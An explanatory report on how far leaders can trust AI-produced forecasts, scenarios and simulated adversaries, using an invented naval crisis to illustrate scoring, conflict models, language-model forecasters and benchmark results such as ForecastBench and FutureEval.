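# AI-Produced Forecasts and Scenarios of Adversary Behaviour: How Far Leaders Should Trust Them

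## What are AI-produced strategic forecasts, and who uses them?

AI-produced strategic forecasting is the use of artificial intelligence to estimate what a foreign government or armed force will do, usually in a dispute that could end in war. Intelligence agencies have long made such estimates. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as something that decision-makers delegate. Policymakers can't sit in on another government's deliberations, so an agency collects what it can and makes sense of it for them. Computers were already used for this work in the 1980s, when the Soviet RYAN programme ran signs of a coming Western nuclear attack through a computer model. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, are newer and can produce a probability, a story or a speech in the voice of a foreign president within seconds.

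An invented crisis shows how much these products differ. Velania, a large state, claims the neighbouring island of Maro. The Velanian navy has moved a third of its ships to ports facing the strait, and Maro's prime minister wants to know what will happen next. Her staff ask an AI system and bring her a sentence, a two-page story and a transcript.

The sentence gives a 20% chance that Velania will blockade Maro within 90 days. This is a *forecast*, a probability given to a defined event by a stated date so that somebody can later score it. On day 91, everyone can agree whether there was a blockade if the word means armed ships turning merchant vessels away from Maro's main port for at least three days, but not if it means "serious pressure at sea". Even with a good definition, the outcome alone cannot show that 20% was the wrong number, since an event with a 20% chance may or may not happen.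 A long run of forecasts could show that the system's 20% forecasts were too low, for example if 45 of every hundred events it put at 20% took place.

The two-page story starts with a coastguard inspection, goes on to a collision and a "customs quarantine", and ends with Maro's power stations short of fuel. It is a *scenario*, a story of how events might unfold, which carries no probability unless someone adds one. Its only claim is that each step could follow from the one before. A logistics officer might disprove that by showing that Velania has too few supply ships to keep the patrols at sea for that long. If Velania does nothing, the scenario is not disproved, because the events could still have happened. The prime minister may learn from it that her country holds eleven days of fuel, but she cannot learn how likely these events are.

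The transcript comes from a *simulated adversary*, an AI system instructed to decide as a particular state or leader would. Here the system played Velania's president and defence minister, and the "president" rejected a landing and ordered the quarantine. The transcript is direct evidence only of what this model chose when given these instructions and this briefing. Treating it as evidence about Velania requires the further assumption that the model chooses as the real leadership would. Only a comparison with the conduct of real leaders could support or refute that assumption.

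War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a small demonstration of how far instructions can drive the result. A team had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, through a crisis over an old border dispute. The players avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided it again after the team gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the team ordered Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. The team ran each version just a few times and acknowledges that it can't say what causes escalation in such games generally. Still, a leader who saw only the last transcript could easily have taken Red for a reckless state, without knowing that the team had changed Red's orders.

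Maro's prime minister needs *strategic warning*, which is notice of a hostile act or major political change early enough for leaders to respond. If it takes four weeks to fill the island's fuel tanks, a 90% forecast that arrives two days before the blockade is accurate but nearly useless. A 20% forecast that arrives two months ahead might be the better warning, depending on the *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases. If 2 in 100 comparable naval build-ups ended in a blockade, 20% is ten times the usual danger and she should start buying fuel. If 20 in 100 did, the forecast adds nothing to what a historian could have told her without looking at Velania.

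### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For the 20% forecast the two possible scores are:

- blockade: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64
- no blockade: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. A single score mostly reflects luck, so the average over many forecasts is a better measure.

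That average combines two qualities that a leader has reason to consider separately. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. For example, suppose three imaginary analysts each forecast whether 100 naval build-ups will end in a blockade, and 20 of them do.

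| Analyst | Forecasts | Blockades that followed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% for all 100 | 20 | 0.16 |
| Boris | 80% for 20 of them, 5% for the other 80 | 16 among the 20, 4 among the 80 | 0.07 |
| Clara | 99% for Boris's 20, 50% for the other 80 | 16 among the 20, 4 among the 80 | 0.24 |

Anna gave the base rate, 20%, for every crisis. She is perfectly calibrated, because the event happened in 20% of them. But her forecasts don't help her government identify which of the hundred crises are dangerous. If it has only enough ships to watch twenty, using her forecasts to choose them is no better than choosing at random. Boris is just as well calibrated, and he also identifies a group of crises where the danger is sixteen times greater than in the rest.

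Clara separates the dangerous crises from the safe ones just as Boris does, but her probabilities are so inflated that she scores worse than Anna. A government deciding where to send its twenty ships would still do much better with Clara than with Anna. But it would do badly to rely on Clara when deciding whether a given crisis justifies calling up reserves, because it would be acting on a forecast of 50% when the real probability is 5%.

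With a base rate *b*, the average Brier score in the table equals *b*(1 − *b*), plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination. In this case *b*(1 − *b*) is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is Anna's whole score. Boris has no penalty and a credit of 0.09, while Clara has the same credit and a penalty of about 0.17. Low scores are easier to get when events are rare, as they are in war and peace. If only 1 build-up in 100 led to a blockade, an analyst who said 1% every time would score about 0.01, which looks excellent, but would never have warned anybody. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate.

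### Confirmed use

American agencies have disclosed a good deal about their use of AI, mostly for simulation, planning and sorting data. They have disclosed much less about using it to estimate the probability of an event by a given date. Known examples include Raven Sentry, which US forces used to try to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, and the products of the company Rhombus Power.

The clearest confirmed use of a simulated foreign leader is at the CIA, whose analysts have long written profiles of leaders to predict their behaviour. According to The New York Times' *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), the agency spent the two years before January 2025 developing a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, said on the record that the tool had gone into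 production. He praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had deployed it, but gave no figure for how often the virtual leaders' answers match the real leaders' conduct.

The agency has since gone further with written analysis. In an April 2026 speech, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said it had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further, saying that no human was involved in writing the report. It may not have been a forecast, since many intelligence reports only pass on what a source said. Ellis also expects AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic software to help draft key judgments, the headline conclusions of an assessment, where an agency usually states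 what it thinks a rival will do. He added that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but that separation may be hard to maintain when analysts are editing a draft the software helped write.

The U.S. Air Force has used AI in a full-scale wargame, an exercise in which people play out the sides of a conflict. The Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) reports a two-week game in Virginia that ended on 27 March 2026, with more than 150 participants, including allied planners. Jamison (2026), in *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform*, calls it the first operational use of WarMatrix, the Air Force's new wargaming software. The players made six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time, and physics-based models helped determine the results. WarMatrix used AI to speed up analysis and kept a record of decisions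 and evidence. This confirms that the Air Force used AI in a wargame, but not that AI played the enemy.

The same caution applies to real operations. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that, during the US strikes on Iran in March 2026, a Central Command spokesperson confirmed that the command was using AI tools. He said the tools were used for initial screening of incoming data so that human analysts could concentrate on verification and higher-level analysis. He did not mention using them to predict Iran's next move.

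Some use of AI forecasts would not appear on any list of programmes. By May 2026 about 1.5 million people in the US defence department were using its AI tools, up from roughly 80,000 a year earlier, according to the department's technology chief, quoted in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026). Most of that use is presumably office work, but any staff officer with a general-purpose chatbot can ask it what Beijing will do next month and get an answer, without any programme office having tested the chatbot for that purpose.

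### Trials and plans

Thunderforge is the best-documented trial. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave the company Scale AI a prototype contract for planning software. The first customers were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe (DefenseScoop, 2025). The stated aims included testing battle scenarios, anticipating threats and "interactive agent-based wargaming", in which AI agents play parts in the game (Defense One, 2025). That June the Indo-Pacific command prepared to use the tools in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy (Defense One, *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025). IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* later described the project as experimental and early-stage, with several agents criticising a war plan and flagging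 weaknesses that human planners had missed. Such criticism can be useful even if the agents cannot predict what the enemy will do.

US Space Command tried something similar in November 2025, when it brought together more than 70 leaders to work on its 2026 campaign order. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes four teams using three AI tools. Each team worked from a different assumption about the command's role, and staff checked the outputs. The tools helped generate many options for the command's own side. This is closest to scenario writing as defined above, and nobody attached odds.

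In October 2026, Harper (2026) reported in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that selected Marines and members of other services would play against an AI-controlled adversary in a tournament called Mindgame, in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. A program may use a carrier group very well in combat and still not help predict whether a government would send one.

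The Air Force, too, "definitely" plans to apply AI to the enemy side of its wargames as well as its own, according to Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis. Speaking on 30 November 2026, he suggested that "personas of commanders" might help to represent the confusion of war (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). At the same event, the retired general David Deptula argued that simulation would be especially useful for China, which has fought no major regional conflict recently that the United States could observe. He is right about the need, but the same lack of observed wars makes a simulated Chinese commander especially hard to check against real behaviour.

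The US military AI strategy of January 2026 includes larger plans. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* announces seven projects, including Ender's Foundry, for AI-enabled simulation, and Agent Network, for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Project Grant is meant to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That would seem to require some estimate of how a rival responds to pressure, though the announcement does not specify a method.

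Wargaming Weekly, a newsletter on wargaming, lists two items from outside the United States in *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 14)*: an evaluation of an AI-powered adversary in a NATO wargame about an Arctic crisis, and a French article on how France and NATO use wargames to prepare for a clash with Russia. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 13)* reports that NATO is asking for more AI in training and simulation. The Arctic game was a trial and the request only expresses an intention, so neither shows that an alliance staff relies on such a system in a real crisis.

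Wargaming Weekly points to an explainer on China's standards for "intelligent wargaming". The standards suggest that Chinese institutions intend to build these decision aids to a common design, but they do not show which headquarters use them or whether their output has ever reached a leader. American officials also treat the question as open. Losey reports that the Air Force is working with the intelligence agencies to understand how adversaries might use AI in war.

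### Vendors' and developers' claims

Companies describe their products with more confidence. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes demonstrations by Palantir, a large US defence contractor, in which an analyst asks a chatbot which enemy unit might be behind some unusual activity. The chatbot answers that it is probably an armoured battalion, then offers ways to respond, including an airstrike. Palantir arranged these demonstrations, and they show the chatbot identifying a unit that is already there rather than predicting what it will do. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page, cites results from Thunderforge. The 36% refers to planning time and doesn't measure whether the staff's view of the enemy is correct.

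*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, counts forecasting among the basic functions of statecraft that AI will alter. It also makes the boldest claim, that within the last year AI has become able to forecast world events about as accurately as experts. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that being true. Unlike a transcript or a planning time, however, this claim can be tested with Brier scores.

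## How does an AI system forecast what an adversary will do?

AI systems forecast an adversary's behaviour in three main ways. Statistical conflict models look for patterns in records of past violence. Language-model forecasters search the news and give a probability for an event described in words. Simulated adversaries play the rival's leaders and produce decisions. Maro's prime minister could order all three and get percentages that look alike but measure different things.

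### Statistical conflict models

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run a public model called the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS). According to PRIO, it produces monthly forecasts, from 1 to 36 months ahead, of deaths in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government.

The model works from a table with one row for each country in each month. The columns hold information available at the time, and the model learns which values tended to come before deaths. ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) describes the columns for a version the team has since replaced. The smallest set has five: deaths in the country the month before, population, and three measures of how long ago different kinds of violence last killed at least five people in a month. Larger sets add political institutions, the economy or the news.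 Researchers sorted 3.5 million newspaper articles into 15 topics. In January 2017 the coverage of Burkina Faso was mostly about civilian life and sport, but by April armed conflict had become the leading topic, which signals a higher risk of fighting later.

The team paired sets of columns with different machine-learning methods to make 48 country-level models. It trained them on data from 1990–2012, used them to forecast 2013–2016, and searched for the weighted combination whose forecasts came closest to the recorded deaths. It then retrained the models on data up to 2016 and tested the combination on 2017–2020.

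Because 87.5% of country-months have no deaths, some of the models separately estimate the chance of any deaths and the number expected if there are any. A 10% chance of fighting, with 50 deaths expected if it occurs, gives a forecast of five. PRIO (2025) published central estimates of this kind from the current version, including 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026 and 4,300 in Sudan. But a forecast of five deaths could mean a small clash every month or a 1% chance of 500 deaths, and a government would prepare for those differently. ESCWA's *Predicted Probability of State-based Deadly Violence*, a map from the UN's commission for Western Asia, instead gives the chance of at least 25 deaths in each country and month, which can be scored against what happens.

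ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, describes a similar system in its *CAST methodology*. CAST forecasts the number of violent events in each province over the next six four-week periods. It also gives a high and a low figure, based on how large its model's errors would have been in that province in the past.

These tables capture leaders' intentions only indirectly, through signs such as military spending, a peace agreement or a change in news coverage. Even those signs may add little to the forecasts. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a model that uses only where and when past violence took place. It beat the 2020 version of ViEWS, which also used political and economic data, on the main accuracy measure for all three types of violence. HydraNet also learns in a different way, so the result doesn't prove that the political data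 were useless. But it suggests that much of these models' accuracy comes from the tendency of violence to continue where it already exists.

The method therefore does worst where strategic warning is most valuable. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier competition even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places. On common measures, most of them scored worse than a rule that always predicted no change. Since Maro is at peace, a model of this kind would probably put its risk near zero, whatever the Velanian navy was doing. The blockade might not appear in the model's data even afterwards, because if nobody died, Maro's row would show zero deaths and the forecast would be scored as correct.

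### Language-model forecasters

The prime minister can ask a language-model forecaster directly whether Velania will blockade Maro for at least three days within the next 90 days. The forecaster consists of a large language model and software, often called a *scaffold*, that organises the searches, stores notes and combines the answers.

An AI system may start by splitting the question into steps. For a blockade to happen, Velania's leaders must decide to use force at sea, choose a blockade over a landing, and keep it up for three days. The model might estimate a 40% chance that they use force, a 60% chance that they choose a blockade if they do, and an 80% chance that a blockade lasts three days once begun. The chance of all three is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 19%.

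*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes such a system answering a civilian question. The writer asked a product from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system set up several subagents, separate copies of the model with their own tasks. It cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. It explained that the figure was low because a series of requirements all had to be met, including a scientific breakthrough, quick approval and wide public use.

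*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes the later steps more precisely. Its system works in a loop of up to ten steps. At each step, the model writes down its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. It then searches the web, opens a page, fetches data or submits its answer. For some questions, the software supplies a base rate at the start, and for others it supplies the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. The market price improved the forecasts substantially, but the base rate made almost no difference because the system's own searches found better data. The base rate might matter much more for a question about secret military activity, with no market and little news.

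Murphy runs the loop five times for each question and averages the results. On one question, all five runs began at 50%, but their searches found different evidence and their forecasts ended up with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A leader who had asked only once could have received any of these forecasts. The system can then recalibrate the average against its own record, for example by raising a 20% forecast to 30% if events it gave a 20% chance have happened 30% of the time. Murphy found no clear overall gain from this step with the main model he tested.

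A single run of his software can't submit a probability below 2%, so it overestimates any event less likely than that. If the real chance of war next month is 1 in 1,000, the lowest probability it can submit is twenty times the real one.

#### Training on resolved questions

Developers also tune the underlying model for forecasting. They take a question that has already resolved, give the model only material from before the answer came out, and have it make several forecasts. Then they score each forecast against the outcome and adjust the model to produce more forecasts like the better ones. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) did this with recent prediction-market questions and news headlines. As *OpenForecaster* explains, developers don't have to wait months for results, because they can ask the model about events that happened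 after its training data ends. This works only if they prevent later information from leaking in, which is why Thinking Machines Lab's *Forecasting with RL* excludes any event that was still open on the date separating training questions from test questions.

What a model learns depends on the questions and answers used to train it. *Curating the Future* describes a project that generated questions automatically from daily news. Training on all of them made the model worse, and only a carefully filtered set improved it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes training on 512 questions from the betting site Polymarket, using the market price as the correct answer instead of the actual outcome. A price is available immediately and varies less than a yes-or-no outcome, but a model trained this way learns to copy the bettors, including their mistakes.

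Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events. The model did its own searching and forecast each event at several dates before it resolved. On one set of new questions from March to May 2026, its Brier score improved from 0.731 before training to 0.626 after. Many of these questions had more than two possible answers, which pushes scores up. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the model did before training.

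Their work also shows how training can distort probabilities. A common method divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. Suppose the right probability of a blockade is 20% and the model's forecasts cluster around it. The Brier scores are then about four times as spread out when a blockade happens as when it doesn't, so the division cuts the influence of each blockade to a quarter. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training pulls the model towards

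(0.2 ÷ 4) / (0.2 ÷ 4 + 0.8) ≈ 6%.

They left the division out. In their tests, dividing made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was right. A developer who counted only right answers would have missed the problem, and a government using the forecasts would have had too little warning.

#### What the added software contributes

Wilson and Bash, of the forecasting website Metaculus, concluded from tournaments up to early 2025 that the base model mattered most and that extra prompts and software brought marginal gains. But most entrants had avoided the strongest model then available because of its cost, so Wilson and Bash couldn't say what good software would add to it. By the autumn 2025 tournament, most entrants used a frontier model (one of the most capable on the market). Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* found that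 differences in software then mattered much more.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the top five systems with added software beat the plain version by 5 to 11 points per question on the tournament's scale. Base models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so good software is worth roughly nine months of progress. That may be an overestimate, because the top five in any tournament have usually had some luck. Systems that used more research services also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42, but that may be because their developers put in more work overall.

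Mantic, a London company, has combined frontier models with its own research software. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, it describes tuning models for forecasting as the next improvement. One of its investors says some government agencies have already integrated its AI into their work (CNA, 2026).

#### What the forecaster can know of intentions

A language-model forecaster can use far more evidence of intentions than a table of past deaths contains, such as a president's speeches, a report of cancelled leave or an unusual order for fuel. Ye and colleagues divide its remaining error into two parts. The system may miss available evidence, or it may find the evidence but assign the wrong probability. Better searching reduces the first kind of error and better training the second. But for Velania, neither can close the gap between the available evidence and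 what the president has privately decided. An agency could add secret reports, but it would still have to assume that its evidence reflects the real plan and that skill on questions people like to bet on carries over to a naval crisis.

### Simulated adversaries

A simulated adversary produces a decision, and someone else must estimate how likely the real adversary is to make it. The designer starts with a role prompt telling the model to act as Velania's president, then adds goals, some history and a briefing on the crisis. She can also create a defence minister and a finance minister and give each of the three a weighted vote. If the president has 4 votes, defence 3 and finance 2, any two of them can outvote the third. If the weights are 5, 3 and 1, the president decides everything. This small change in the weights produces a different kind of government, and the designer may have little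 evidence for choosing between the two.

The simulation then proceeds in turns. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design by Rivera and colleagues in which eight AI "nation agents" went through a 14-day crisis. Each responded to the others by choosing from 27 set actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. The researchers used three starting scenarios: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyber-attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds on that design but changes the descriptions of the nations, the scenarios, the list of actions and the models. Any of these can affect the result. For example, if the list of actions doesn't include a quarantine, the simulated Velania can't impose one.

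*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same reading material and options as human players in a set of geopolitical exercises. The models can therefore be compared directly with the players, although the players were students, not heads of government.

In a transcript, the "president" may explain that he fears a rival in his own party and can't back down, but that motive came from the designer or the model's training data, not from Velania. The model may also make poor use of the character it is given. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models failed to capture meaningful differences between opponents. If newer models share this weakness, prompts describing a cautious president and a reckless one could produce much the same decisions. Some researchers avoid comparing their models with real governments at all. *Multi-Agent Strategic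 Games with LLMs* (2026) states that its primary aim is not to claim that the models directly mirror human decision-makers or states.

### Why 300 runs in 1,000 are not a 30% forecast

Suppose Maro's staff run their simulation 1,000 times, and Velania escalates in 300 of the runs. The 30% is a *run frequency*, the share of runs that end in a given way. It describes the simulation, though the staff will be tempted to present it to the prime minister as the chance that Velania will escalate.

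A language model writes by drawing each next word at random from a set of candidates, some likelier than others. If the staff change nothing between runs, the runs differ only because of these random draws. All 1,000 runs share the same prompt, training data and assumptions about Velania, so if the prompt is wrong about the president's aims, every run repeats the error. Reporting the results as a poll is misleading, because they are in effect one analyst's answers to the same question asked 1,000 times.

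More runs give a more precise estimate of how often the simulation produces an outcome, but not of how likely that outcome is in Velania. The usual 95% margin around 300 in 1,000 is about 27% to 33%, and a million runs would narrow it to about a tenth of a percentage point either side. That 30% share also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words and that has no counterpart in Velania. When it is set near zero, the model takes the most likely word almost every time, and nearly all 1,000 runs might end the same way.

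The same count can be a forecast when it comes from a statistical model. Hegre and colleagues asked the teams in their challenge to submit up to 1,000 draws of the number of deaths in each country and month. If 300 of a team's 1,000 draws are above 25 deaths, the team has forecast a 30% chance of more than 25 deaths. The forecast may be bad, but the team meant the spread of its draws to represent uncertainty about real deaths, and the organisers score it against the number that occur. Nobody has fitted the spread of a language model's word choices to the uncertainty about Velania.

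Agreement between runs is also a poor guide to certainty. When Murphy added the written record of evidence to his forecasting system, the typical spread between one model's runs on market questions fell from 0.094 to 0.030, even though the questions were the same and the events were no more predictable.

#### Changing the prompt

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. Maro's staff could test for this by changing one sentence about what the president expects. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

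| Sentence in the prompt | Runs in which Velania escalates | Staff's probability that the sentence is true |
|---|---|---|
| He expects Maro to give in | 550 of 1,000 | 10% |
| He is unsure how Maro will respond | 300 of 1,000 | 40% |
| He expects Maro to resist | 120 of 1,000 | 50% |

The original 30% came from the middle row. Weighting each row by the probability the staff gave it yields 0.1 × 55% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.5 × 12%, or about 24%. This is an improvement because it accounts for doubt about what the president expects, but the most important numbers, the weights, came from the staff. The 24% can also still be read as a probability of escalation only if the model escalates as often as the real president would in each of the three cases.

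#### Turning the count into a probability

The staff would first have to define escalation as a real-world event, such as the three-day blockade, and match the simulation's turns to the 90 days. Then they would have to run the same set-up on many past crises, starting each from what people knew at the time, and compare the counts with what happened.

Imagine they had 1,000 past naval build-ups, of which 20 ended in a blockade. Suppose Velania's stand-in escalated in at least 30% of runs for 12 of those 20, and for 196 of the 980 that ended peacefully. Of the 208 build-ups with a count that high, 12 led to a blockade, so a count of 30% or more would justify a forecast of about 6%. The prime minister would be badly misled if she heard "30%". The simulation would still have been worth running, because 6% is about three times the base rate of 2%. If the staff later changed the prompt or the model,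 they would have to work out the conversion again.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the actions of simulated governments with those of real ones in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Researchers can use this comparison to see whether models escalate more often than leaders have. To turn the number of runs that escalate into a probability, they would also have to show that this number is higher for the crises that really did escalate. Maro's staff will not find a thousand comparable build-ups, and the model was probably trained on accounts of how the famous ones ended.

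## How accurate are AI forecasts of political and military events?

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters on general questions about the next few months, so OpenAI's claim is roughly right for the questions used in forecasting tournaments. But few of those questions seem to concern a hostile leader's decision, and the main published results don't include a separate score for those that do. Systems designed to predict war have a weaker record.

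### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for their exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. These included the top system, from a company called Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

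Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market questions" about events that people are betting on or forecasting on sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED's records of political violence.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum writer who also released the code, reports that 39 superforecasters gave a single set of forecasts on 21 July 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts that of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have resolved, and the market averaged 0.1003, so their adjusted score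 is −0.0173. Cassi's is slightly better, at −0.0220. The gap is roughly what a forecaster gains by saying 80% instead of 79% when the event happens.

The institute then calculated a p-value for each leading system, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually treat only a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, and none of these is that low. The systems and the superforecasters may still differ in accuracy, because a test with few questions can easily miss a modest gap. The institute says the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

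AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 entries ranked above them in the institute's preliminary table. The institute considers the market questions more important, and on these Cassi became the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. Looking up figures and working out base rates helps with dataset questions, and language models do both quickly. Market questions more often require a judgement about an event that has never happened before.

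The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have released any results from it by early December.

### The objections to ForecastBench

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is the best-known reply. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has as much interest in doubting the result as OpenAI has in believing it, but its arguments can still be judged on their merits.

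Its main complaint is that AI systems improve every month while the human score dates from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although in research from the project that led to the company, teams consistently beat individuals. The institute accepts part of this and warns that its comparison grows less reliable with time. Dominus checked whether the mix of questions had skewed the superforecasters' score and found that correcting for it changed the score by only 0.0006. But that check doesn't measure how well a team of superforecasters would do today, with time to argue and revise. The comparison is also valid only if markets were as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024.

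Another complaint is that the AI systems may be copying. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus measured what the price is worth on the benchmark's 100-point index, where a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
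|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own plain models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Most AI systems would have done better by copying the price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none was reliably better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, some of which would look impressive by luck. Cassi is a partial exception because it beat the price when tested alone (p = 0.004). Testing it alone is reasonable because the institute had singled it out before Dominus ran the tests. The superforecasters, who also had the price, beat it too when tested alone.

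Real-money betting also provides some evidence that AI forecasts can do more than copy market prices. FutureSearch's portfolio on the betting site Kalshi grew by 6% between June and September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. A system that only copied prices could not profit by betting against them. A modest profit over a few months could be luck, but it is also what one would expect if the system sometimes finds mistakes in the prices.

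The first row of the table is the worrying one for Maro, because no one runs a deep, well-informed market on what Velania's president has privately decided. The government would have to rely on a system working without a market price. That system would presumably do better than 51.5, because those plain models lacked the research tools of the leading entries, but it is unclear how much better. About half of ForecastBench's market questions also have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means that traders consider them almost settled. Questions about a naval crisis serious enough to worry a cabinet are unlikely to be so close to settled.

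Good Judgment also argues that the market questions are less novel than the institute suggests. The institute's examples include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can make a good start on those questions with existing sports and temperature data.

Good Judgment prefers a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI system matched the market but didn't beat it, and its explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut rates, but this is a single case, and Good Judgment chose it.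 The Fed also tries to prepare the public for its decisions, whereas a president planning a surprise blockade would try to hide the plan.

ForecastBench is also limited by its yes-or-no format. A government may need to know how many ships Velania will send or how long a blockade will last, and a system that is good at yes-or-no questions could be poor at estimating numbers. The institute plans to add questions that require a range of values. Metaculus tournaments already include numerical questions.

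### FutureEval

FutureEval is Metaculus's series of tournaments for AI forecasters, or bots. It avoids the problem of the old human baseline because professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots, 62 of them run by Metaculus, forecast on 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. For the bot team, it chose the ten bots that scored best on the questions the professionals did not answer, so that luck on the 99 shared questions could not earn a bot a place. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

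The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The intervals are from Metaculus's report on the second quarter of 2025 and its spring 2026 report, and the summer score is from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
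| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 41% when the professionals gave it 50%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 49.9%, a difference too small to affect any decision. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time.

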